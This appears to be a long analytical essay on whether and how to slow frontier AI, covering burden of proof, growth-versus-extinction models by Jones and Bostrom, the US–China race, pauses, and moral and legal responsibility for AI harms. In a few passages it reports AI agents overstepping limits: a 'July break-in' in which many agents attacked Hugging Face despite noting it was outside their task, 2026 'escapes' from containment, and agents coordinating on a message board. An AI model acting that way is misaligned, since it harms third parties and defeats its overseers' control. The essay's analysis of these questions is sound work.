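Missing evidence counts against building a system if builders must prove that it is safe, but in the builders' favour if the government must prove that it is dangerous. There is so little evidence about how well people can check advanced AI that the choice of who must prove their case may decide whether special limits are justified.

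There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on AI developers. They have the evidence, and they take most of the profit while outsiders carry much of the risk. Wrongly approving a catastrophic system is also worse than wrongly delaying a safe one, because a regulator can end a delay later but may be unable to correct a mistaken approval.

No AI company could now meet a standard like aviation's, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Fears about new models have also been wrong before. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote short passages of text, for about nine months because it feared misuse, but little misuse followed.

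A sensible rule would demand more evidence as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. Most products would then stay under ordinary rules, and builders would bear the burden of proof only for systems whose failure could cause permanent harm. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgement calls when the science of assessing AI risk is so poor. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He prefers caps on computing power for research, which neither side has to justify case by case. However, a cap slows safe research as well as dangerous research.

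### The price of delay

A delay is worthwhile if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the delay. Set the loss at 1, meaning everything at stake, and suppose that a delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. The expected benefit is 1% of everything at stake. A delay that costs 0.5% passes the test, and one that costs 2% fails.

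The case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks another year would not change it has no reason to wait a year, though she may have an excellent reason never to build the system. Someone who thinks a year's delay would cut the risk from 3% to 1% has a good reason to wait.

Delay can also increase other risks. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that a safe superintelligence could protect people from dangers such as engineered viruses, so postponing it leaves them exposed for longer. If those dangers pose a 0.1% risk each year and AI would remove them, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk and cancels the benefit in the example. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined,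 and tends to increase it otherwise.

How much is lost by waiting also depends on whose interests count. If humanity could last another million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of that future, and lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would save, on average, a hundred times as much. But people alive today may not have many years left, so for them a delay could mean dying before the cures AI might bring.

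### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. The Stanford economist's simpler model gives a rule for when to keep using AI:

δ × v(c) < g

Here δ is the yearly chance that AI kills everyone, g is the growth rate it makes possible, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is now about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes $40,000. If AI raises growth to 10% a year with an extinction risk of 1%, the left side is 6% and people should use AI. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the useful result is how sensitive the decision is to them.

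As people get richer, they value a year of life more, and eventually further growth no longer justifies the risk. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the optimal choice in the model is to run AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the optimal choice is to stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction.

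In a second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
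| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because the benefit anyone can get from consumption is limited. Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more. People who would live 200 years instead of 100 if all went well have a reason to accept a serious risk of dying now.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people's longer lives count for more. The last figure is hard to take as advice, because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people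 would disagree.

The model also compares adopting AI only with never adopting it, so a risk below the limit is not a reason to hurry. In the table, adoption is the better choice if γ is 2, AI halves the death rate and the risk is 20%. But waiting could be better still if two years of work would halve that risk. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out this option. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses, and after an error in his code was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

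Jones's results also suggest why people disagree about AI. The poor gain much more from each extra dollar, so in his model they should accept more risk than the rich. A global pause agreed by wealthy countries would impose its largest economic cost on poor people, who would have little say in it.

### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist.

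His first calculation is simple. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everybody. This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The spectacular figure therefore depends on the assumption that AI would nearly abolish ageing. It also depends on using an average, since at a risk of 97% almost everyone would probably die so that a lucky few worlds could contain very long lives. Bostrom's later models count each extra year of life for less than the one before, and he finds that high risks are still often acceptable.

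Bostrom then asks how long people should wait for AI to become safer. His model assumes that the risk of dying from other causes is constant until the launch, so a life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die each year. If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the gain is only one point and people should launch at once. If it removes 20% a year, they should wait about three years, and if it removes 90%, about 15 months. Across his examples, the longest waits are best when safety improves fairly slowly, and most of the delays he recommends are under ten years.

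Assuming a constant death rate overstates the deaths during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, not 2.5%, because most people are not close to death. At that rate, a further year would have to lower the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points to pass the test. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he means a fall from 20% to 10% over two years, the delay easily passes either version of the test.

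Other assumptions also change the answer. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer wait, because centuries of extra life then count for less. Expecting life after superintelligence to be much better favours a shorter wait. For many cases, Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully. This advice assumes people can hold a finished system safely in the laboratory, which the escapes of 2026 make doubtful. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he left out the aim of reducing existential risk for its own sake and other factors that affect the best timing overall.

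In the models of Jones and Bostrom, lost benefits are a strong objection to an indefinite ban if AI would extend life dramatically and the risk is moderate. The objection is weak against a delay of a few months, or a rule that leaves existing AI models and medical tools available.

### The Chinese lead

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports of similar views in Washington. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable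 but also wanted the country to stay ahead.

A US slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies as well, because they learn a great deal from American models. One method is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, and estimates that the lag would be 13 or 14 months if China could not follow so closely. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. If they kept each new model private for another six months, those rivals would have nothing newer to copy in that time, and the American lead might hardly change.

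However, holding back releases does not slow research inside the American companies, where the danger of self-improving AI would arise. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects these limits to use up only part of America's lead. These estimates are uncertain, and they are least reassuring for software. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most and is closest to the United States in software, and writing software is most of AI research.

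The United States can probably slow down on its own for some months without losing its lead, but not for many years. Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and on copying, which he thinks could widen the lead significantly over three to five years. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would seem large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be, and none had a clear answer. Without one, the country can always put off slowing down to get further ahead.

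The objection also depends on the assumption that whoever wins the race will control the result. If a superintelligence obeyed nobody, it would matter much less which country had built it. The less likely a person thinks control is, the more they should worry about the race itself rather than about China winning it.

The Chinese government has also rejected the American calls, which the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed as fearmongering. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, who told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." He wanted rules to make AI trustworthy without holding back its development. The Chinese experts in Qi's article regard both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. Amodei wants both a slowdown and tighter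 chip controls, which lends some support to that suspicion and may make the global agreement he also wants harder to reach. Still, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so they can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down.

### Incumbents and the concentration of power

Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) quotes Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, who says that a pause is manageable for those with resources but not for those still building their careers. A leading company's call for rules is also suspicious when its rivals would struggle to afford them.

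The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A freeze on training would keep every company in its current position, which benefits the leader. A waiting period that applies only to models more capable than any earlier model restricts the leader most and lets others catch up. Rules with a high fixed cost, such as embedded evaluators, should apply only to the few companies near the frontier. Anthropic's stake in a proposal is a reason to examine it closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

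A related worry is that limits would concentrate power in the state. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei gives officials a kill switch without saying who would restrain them. A government that can decide which models may exist could favour its friends or exempt a military project from the rules. Published criteria, appeals to a court and independent inspectors reduce this danger but don't remove it.

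An unrestricted race can concentrate power too. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Altman names two major risks of AI, loss of control and excessive power in the hands of one person or company. If AI research becomes automated, a company with a lead of a few months might extend it until nobody could compete. Defenders of limits can therefore argue that limits prevent a monopoly, provided they don't give the regulator one instead.

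### When a pause ends

A pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. McAleese mentions a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could make AI more dangerous. During a ban on large training runs, factories would keep making chips and researchers would find more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the estimates, and a company doubles its chips during a two-year pause, its first training run afterward could achieve what would have taken 18 times its original computing power before the pause. Progress that overseers might otherwise have watched over several generations of models could arrive in one.

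This is a serious objection to a pause that covers only training and ends all at once. Governments could lift the restrictions in stages, or limit chip production and research as well, but both would need tighter control for longer. Pacing avoids more of the problem because companies keep producing intermediate models that people can study. But even a sudden jump after a pause comes later than the same progress would have without one. If safety researchers use the time well, they may be better prepared for the jump than they would have been for gradual progress two years earlier. The worst case would be a pause in which safety research also stopped for lack of new models to test.

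### Resilience instead of limits

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding AI's failures. Banks, hospitals and power companies would strengthen their defences, often with the help of AI, and governments would collect incident reports and prepare to respond. They worry that restricting AI to a few approved companies would create single points of failure. They also think that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI develops like other technologies.

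Resilience is useful no matter who is right about superintelligence. A hospital that can run without its computers for a week is safer from criminals, software faults and AI agents. Resilience also protects against models from countries that ignore any agreement.

Resilience is a poor substitute for a limit if the failure would leave nobody able to recover. Even when recovery is possible, defences take time to build. A company can take one day to release a model that finds security holes, while a hospital may take months to repair the holes in its systems. Some delay to frontier models would give the hospital time to catch up. The choice between resilience and limits therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders can act.

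### Whether safety can make the disaster worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise the stranger objection that safety work could increase the harm AI eventually does. By analogy, if a levee is bound to break one day, each repair gives people more time to build houses behind it, so the flood destroys more of them when it comes.

The three philosophers assume that AI will eventually cause a disaster, defined as one that kills at least 10,000 people. They expect the disaster to do more damage the more powerful AI has become by then, and they expect safety work to delay it. On these assumptions, safety work makes the first disaster worse on average, so people who want to reduce harm should not do safety work.

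They consider the objections that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, that people might reduce the damage when a disaster occurs, and that the total harm over time might matter more than the first disaster. They reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it does not. If safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead, and the later this happens, the worse it will be. They also think their reasoning applies to each later disaster.

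The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that disaster is certain. Suppose that without safety work a disaster is certain and does 100 units of harm. If safety work raises the harm from a disaster to 150 units but lowers the chance of one to 60%, the expected harm falls to 90. The philosophers' arguments show that safety will probably never be perfect, but not that the chance of disaster must stay near 100%. People can also learn from small failures without anyone deciding to let 10,000 people die.

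The argument is even weaker as an objection to limits, because a lasting limit on capability would keep the disaster small, as a ban on building behind the levee would. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. The argument is a bigger problem for the oversight view, since better oversight gives companies the confidence to build more powerful systems. It also applies to a temporary pause if companies end the pause with more confidence than the safety research justifies.

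### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei wants to slow AI down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

Zvi points out that the first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. He also says Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

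Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, agrees with much of Amodei's plan but thinks it far too short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

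This plan addresses the weakness of a purely American slowdown, but an early pause is a risky way to open negotiations. If the talks lasted a year and China kept building, the United States could lose much of the lead that gives it bargaining power. Amodei's plan keeps more of the lead but may not leave enough time for safety research. The choice between them depends mainly on how long that research needs, and neither man has strong evidence about that.

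Some critics in the industry think the debate over how fast to develop AI distracts from more immediate problems. Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security told TechRadar that companies are struggling to control the agents they already use, and that slowing the next generation will not secure the current one. John Strand, who owns another security firm, expected restrictions adopted by individual companies or countries to fail until the United States and China agreed on them.

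Advocates of a ban think even Lifland's fallback accepts too much risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day waiting period.

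Häggström's driver is safe once the car stops, but Bostrom's patient dies if the doctors do nothing. A healthy ten-year-old is more like the driver, since she could wait 20 years for safer AI and still benefit from it for most of her life. An 80-year-old with heart disease is more like the patient, and may reasonably want to take a risk that the child's parents would refuse.

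## Moral responsibility under each position

When an AI system does serious harm, the blame on the oversight view falls mainly on whoever chose the system's task, set up the checks and accepted the result. On the limits view, it falls mainly on whoever decided to build a system that nobody could control. Some philosophers worry instead that nobody will be to blame.

### Control and knowledge

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Philosophers such as Kiener (2025) call these requirements the control condition and the epistemic condition. A nurse who injects a drug that the factory mislabelled controls the syringe but doesn't know what is in it. A passenger who sees the driver about to run a red light knows what is coming but can't reach the brake. Neither deserves blame, though the nurse would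 if she had skipped a routine test that would have revealed the mistake.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how the two conditions divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The user can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode and she could not have planned for it.

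### How a responsibility gap arises

Matthias argues that this division breaks down for machines that learn. A conventional programmer writes every line and can find and correct the mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned across a mass of numbers that nobody can read, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it also keeps learning in use, by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it works and not a manufacturing defect.

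One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest average wait, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay. A human also cannot supervise a machine that knows more than she does or reacts too fast for her. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

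This argument makes responsibility depend on whether the maker could predict the particular act. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a crowded street can't predict whom the bricks will hit, but she knows enough to deserve blame. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats that as a separate point, but it is central to the limits view.

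In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues by elimination that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what an autonomous weapon does. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not foresee. A commander is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk when he fired. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. The aircraft can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that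 armies should not use such weapons.

He compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do. The comparison weakens his argument. If a child soldier kills a family, most people would blame the commander who gave him the rifle, and would blame him more than if he had sent a trained adult. Although the commander did not control the killing, he decided whether the child went into battle.

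### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the kind of control that would prevent a responsibility gap. They set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. On their account, a person doesn't have to steer the system or approve each of its actions, but being present isn't enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control.

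Tracking means the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and would have acted differently if those reasons or the facts had been different. For example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an AI agent that stays within its permissions only because it has not found a way around them does not track its overseers' reasons for setting those limits.

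Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for them. The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the army's business. The commander accepts responsibility for its use, but he has had too little training and overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that nobody is then properly responsible.

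Tracing is less demanding than Aguirre's five requirements for control, because a person can know what a system can do without following its reasoning. But a growing capability gap makes even this harder, since builders may learn of an ability only when the system uses it. The condition still covers what a person is in a position to understand, so she can't escape responsibility by not asking. Before the repairs of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's leaders could have learned about the agents' message board from their own staff.

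Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who have to rely on automatic systems in an emergency. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers should make that check possible. If he skips the check, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent when it happened. If he could not have discovered the fault, the designers or mechanics may be responsible instead.

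Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A weapon that faithfully carries out its commander's war crime can meet both conditions for it, and the commander is then plainly guilty. The concept also remains vague in practice, and Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition.

### The supervisor who cannot read the work

On the oversight view, people are responsible for the parts of the process they control: the choice of the AI's task, the quality of the checks, or the decision to accept the result. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar rule, that a person's responsibility should match both her ability and her authority to control the system.

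Suppose a bank has one employee approve every change AI agents make to its payment software. He receives 400 changes a day, which leaves him 72 seconds for each, and he can't read the programming language they're written in. He approves them all, and one sends thousands of people's wages to the wrong accounts.

The reviewer had the authority to stop the change but could not tell that he should. It would be unfair to blame him for missing a fault he could not have found. He is to blame for signing, because he was telling other people that someone had checked the work when he knew that nobody had. How much he is to blame depends on what else he could have done. If he claimed to know the language to get the job, he deserves a great deal of blame. If he told his manager that he couldn't do the reviews and she ordered him to keep signing, most of the blame is hers. She controlled the number of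 reviewers, the number of changes and whether to use agents on the payment system. A comprehension audit would have exposed the problem before anyone lost their wages.

The oversight view has a sensible answer in principle about who is responsible, but in practice people tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

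Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

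The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle of attack became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Much of the news coverage focused on the pilots.

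In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

Elish does not claim that these operators did everything right, and the driver's job was to watch the road. People also do not always blame the operator. When a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months on the causes, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. But the pattern of blaming operators is a serious problem for the oversight view. If a company wants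 to use AI faster than its staff can check it, it has a reason to keep a human approver even if he catches nothing, because he will take the blame.

One remedy is for someone senior to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could agree to answer for what a machine does in exchange for the prestige of an office. An AI company might require a named executive to accept responsibility for everything its agents do. Her agreement would not make her guilty of a fault she could not have known about, but she would have to explain it and make amends. The agreement would also give her a strong reason to ask questions before the agents started work. The arrangement is fair only if she can refuse to let them start, because otherwise she would take the blame for a decision she did not control.

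### The driver and the tiger

People who hold the limits view trace responsibility further back, to the decision to build. Suppose a woman who has been awake for 22 hours sets out on a long drive, falls asleep and hits a cyclist. She had no control or knowledge when she hit him, but people blame her because she had both when she decided to drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a drunk driver to make the same point, and add that he would not be responsible if someone had secretly drugged his tea.

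A driver who falls asleep at the wheel is more blameworthy if she knew she was tired. If she had felt well rested and fallen asleep because of an undiagnosed illness, she would have a good excuse. Similarly, a developer who says after a disaster that nobody could have controlled the AI is excused only if he had no reason to expect this beforehand. If he did expect it, he is admitting that he took the risk knowingly.

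Developers can reply that they know much less about their risk than the tired driver does about hers, since tired driving is known to cause crashes and nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. But the driver doesn't know that she will crash either, and most people who drive tired get home safely. She is to blame for taking an unreasonable risk with other people's lives, and is reckless even if she arrives safely. Executives who have publicly warned that they might lose control of their systems have acknowledged such a risk. Those who sincerely believe that their safeguards will work have a better excuse, but only if they looked hard for evidence that they won't, because declining to study a danger doesn't free a company from blame.

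The driver might also be justified if she was taking a badly injured child to hospital and no ambulance was available. Amodei offers a similar defence when he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He accepts the risk but claims that not building would be worse. This is a respectable argument, but the driver can't use it if she never tried to call an ambulance. Likewise, a company that relies on it should support agreements that would make the race unnecessary.

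A tiger is a harder case, because its keeper can take every precaution. No amount of training makes a tiger safe, so he relies on the cage. Suppose he has built an excellent one, inspects it daily and keeps the tiger for a breeding programme that may save the species. An earthquake breaks the wall, and the tiger kills a neighbour. Many people would say he should compensate the family even though he did nothing wrong, and strict liability makes that intuition law. Few would call him a murderer. If he had kept the tiger in his flat to impress his friends, many people would blame him severely, although his control over the tiger's character would have been the same.

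Whether it is wrong to keep a tiger one can't control depends on the cage, the purpose and what the keeper knew about both. This supports the oversight view, since a developer with excellent containment is like a careful keeper. But AI systems, unlike tigers, can get better at escaping every few months, and one system can become a thousand. A keeper whose tiger has escaped twice, the second time from a rebuilt cage, can't call a third escape bad luck. He needs good evidence that a new cage will hold before he buys a stronger tiger.

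Blaming the builder does not excuse anyone else. If the exhausted driver's employer had threatened to fire her unless she made the delivery, both would be to blame, and she would not be half as guilty because he was guilty too. Similarly, a developer can be to blame for releasing a system it couldn't control, and a hospital for connecting that system to its drug supply. A warning to customers reduces the developer's blame only if it had good reason to think they could act on the warning. The question of how blame falls on builder and user did not arise in the July break-in, because OpenAI was both.

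### Many firms and one risk

The driver and the keeper each create a risk alone, while AI companies contribute to a shared one. A company can do enormous wrong by contributing to a risk this large, even if its share is small. If five firms each run an independent 2% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the total risk is 9.6%. If one firm stops, the total falls to 7.8%. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction of 1.8 percentage points saves around 150 million lives on average, though the firm may think it too small to justify stopping.

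Some contributions to AI development are tiny, such as those of a junior engineer or a supplier of cooling fans. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to notice, but who together cause agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do serious harm. This makes it hard to excuse the engineer just because her contribution was small, although she may have had far less knowledge and choice than her employer.

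A firm has a better defence if its rivals would take over its customers and staff as soon as it stopped, because the total risk might then not fall at all. This doesn't make it innocent, just as a man who sells a gun to someone he knows is planning a murder can't excuse himself by saying the shop next door would have sold it. But if stopping alone would achieve nothing, the firm's main duty becomes helping to bring about an agreement under which all the firms slow down. A firm loses this defence if it says competition leaves it no choice while lobbying against any rule that would also bind its competitors.

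Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can settle who is responsible for a robot's actions by distributing responsibility along the chain of command. A company can similarly distribute responsibility among its managers. Rival companies have no common commander, and their closest equivalent is a government. If the companies ask for a common limit and the government refuses, the government shares responsibility for what follows.

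### Whether there is a gap at all

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who think they exist but are not very worrying, and those who worry about them. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is one of the doubters. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Besides blaming people, we ask them to explain themselves, demand that they put things right, and change how we deal with them. Some of these responses are available even when a machine does something nobody foresaw.

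This is a useful correction, because an explanation and a repair are often what victims most want. But it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who worried that we might punish people who don't deserve it or find nobody who does. If an AI system kills a man's daughter, the company can explain what happened and retrain the model, but there may still be nobody who deserves blame for her death.

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would matter, and both questions are hard to answer. If the people who used a system could foresee that it might do serious harm, they are responsible for taking the risk. If nobody could have foreseen the harm even with great care, it resembles an ordinary accident. Matthias accepts that when a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm,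 nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Sparrow would reply that we can tolerate occasional accidents but not a technology whose harms are typically nobody's responsibility. This is a good reason to avoid creating such harms on a large scale, but it needs evidence that they will be typical. In the incidents of 2026, people had warnings and there were several candidates for blame.

Kiener thinks the real difficulty is an abundance of people who are each responsible, the opposite of a gap. That fits the bank example, where the employee, his manager and the people who set the manager's targets all did something wrong. Each can still escape blame by pointing to the others. Elish discusses this as the "problem of many hands", a term used by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

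*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it equally has to make a choice that may haunt her for life, and letting a machine choose could spare her that. The argument is attractive when either choice would be reasonable, but it is a poor defence of a gap that a company could have prevented, especially if the company benefits from it.

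Supporters of limits contradict themselves if they say both that nobody would be responsible for an AI disaster and that the builders would be, unless the two claims concern different things. Nobody may be responsible for choosing the particular deaths, while the builders are responsible for choosing to run the risk. Most of the moral case for limits rests on the builders' responsibility, so it does not require a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody is responsible.

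### Holding the AI responsible

In reply to Sparrow, The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether an AI system that makes its own decisions should answer for them. The idea is more plausible now than when Sparrow wrote. In the July break-in, many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway, while a few refused. It would be natural to blame a person who recognised a reason not to do something and did it anyway.

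It is difficult to say whether the agents understood that reason or only produced text about it. Sparrow sets a demanding standard. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way we took seriously. If we later found we had punished the wrong robot, we would have to feel we had gravely wronged it. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person with claims on us. Sending it to war in place of a human soldier would then save nobody from harm, and making it work without pay or choice would be hard to defend.

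Even if blame requires only that a system can recognise its mistake and change, not that it can suffer, it is unclear what we would be blaming. Most of the July agents ran on the same model. Deleting one agent would leave the model as it was, and retraining the model would also change the copies that had refused to take part. Retraining is also more like repairing a brake than punishing a driver. It may prevent further harm, but it doesn't make anyone answer to the victims for the harm already done.

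The more practical objection is that companies would find it convenient to blame an AI system for harm they helped cause. Even if the system could be responsible, its builders would be no less so, just as a man who trains a boy to steal is still to blame for the thefts after the boy is old enough to know better.

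## Legal liability under each position

A company sued in California cannot defend itself by saying that its AI caused the harm on its own. Civil courts decide who must pay for a harm or stop causing it, and the two positions suggest different rules. If careful people can control AI, the natural rule is negligence, which makes companies pay for harm they cause by carelessness. If no amount of care is enough, strict liability fits better, because it makes a company pay even if it was careful.

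### Negligence

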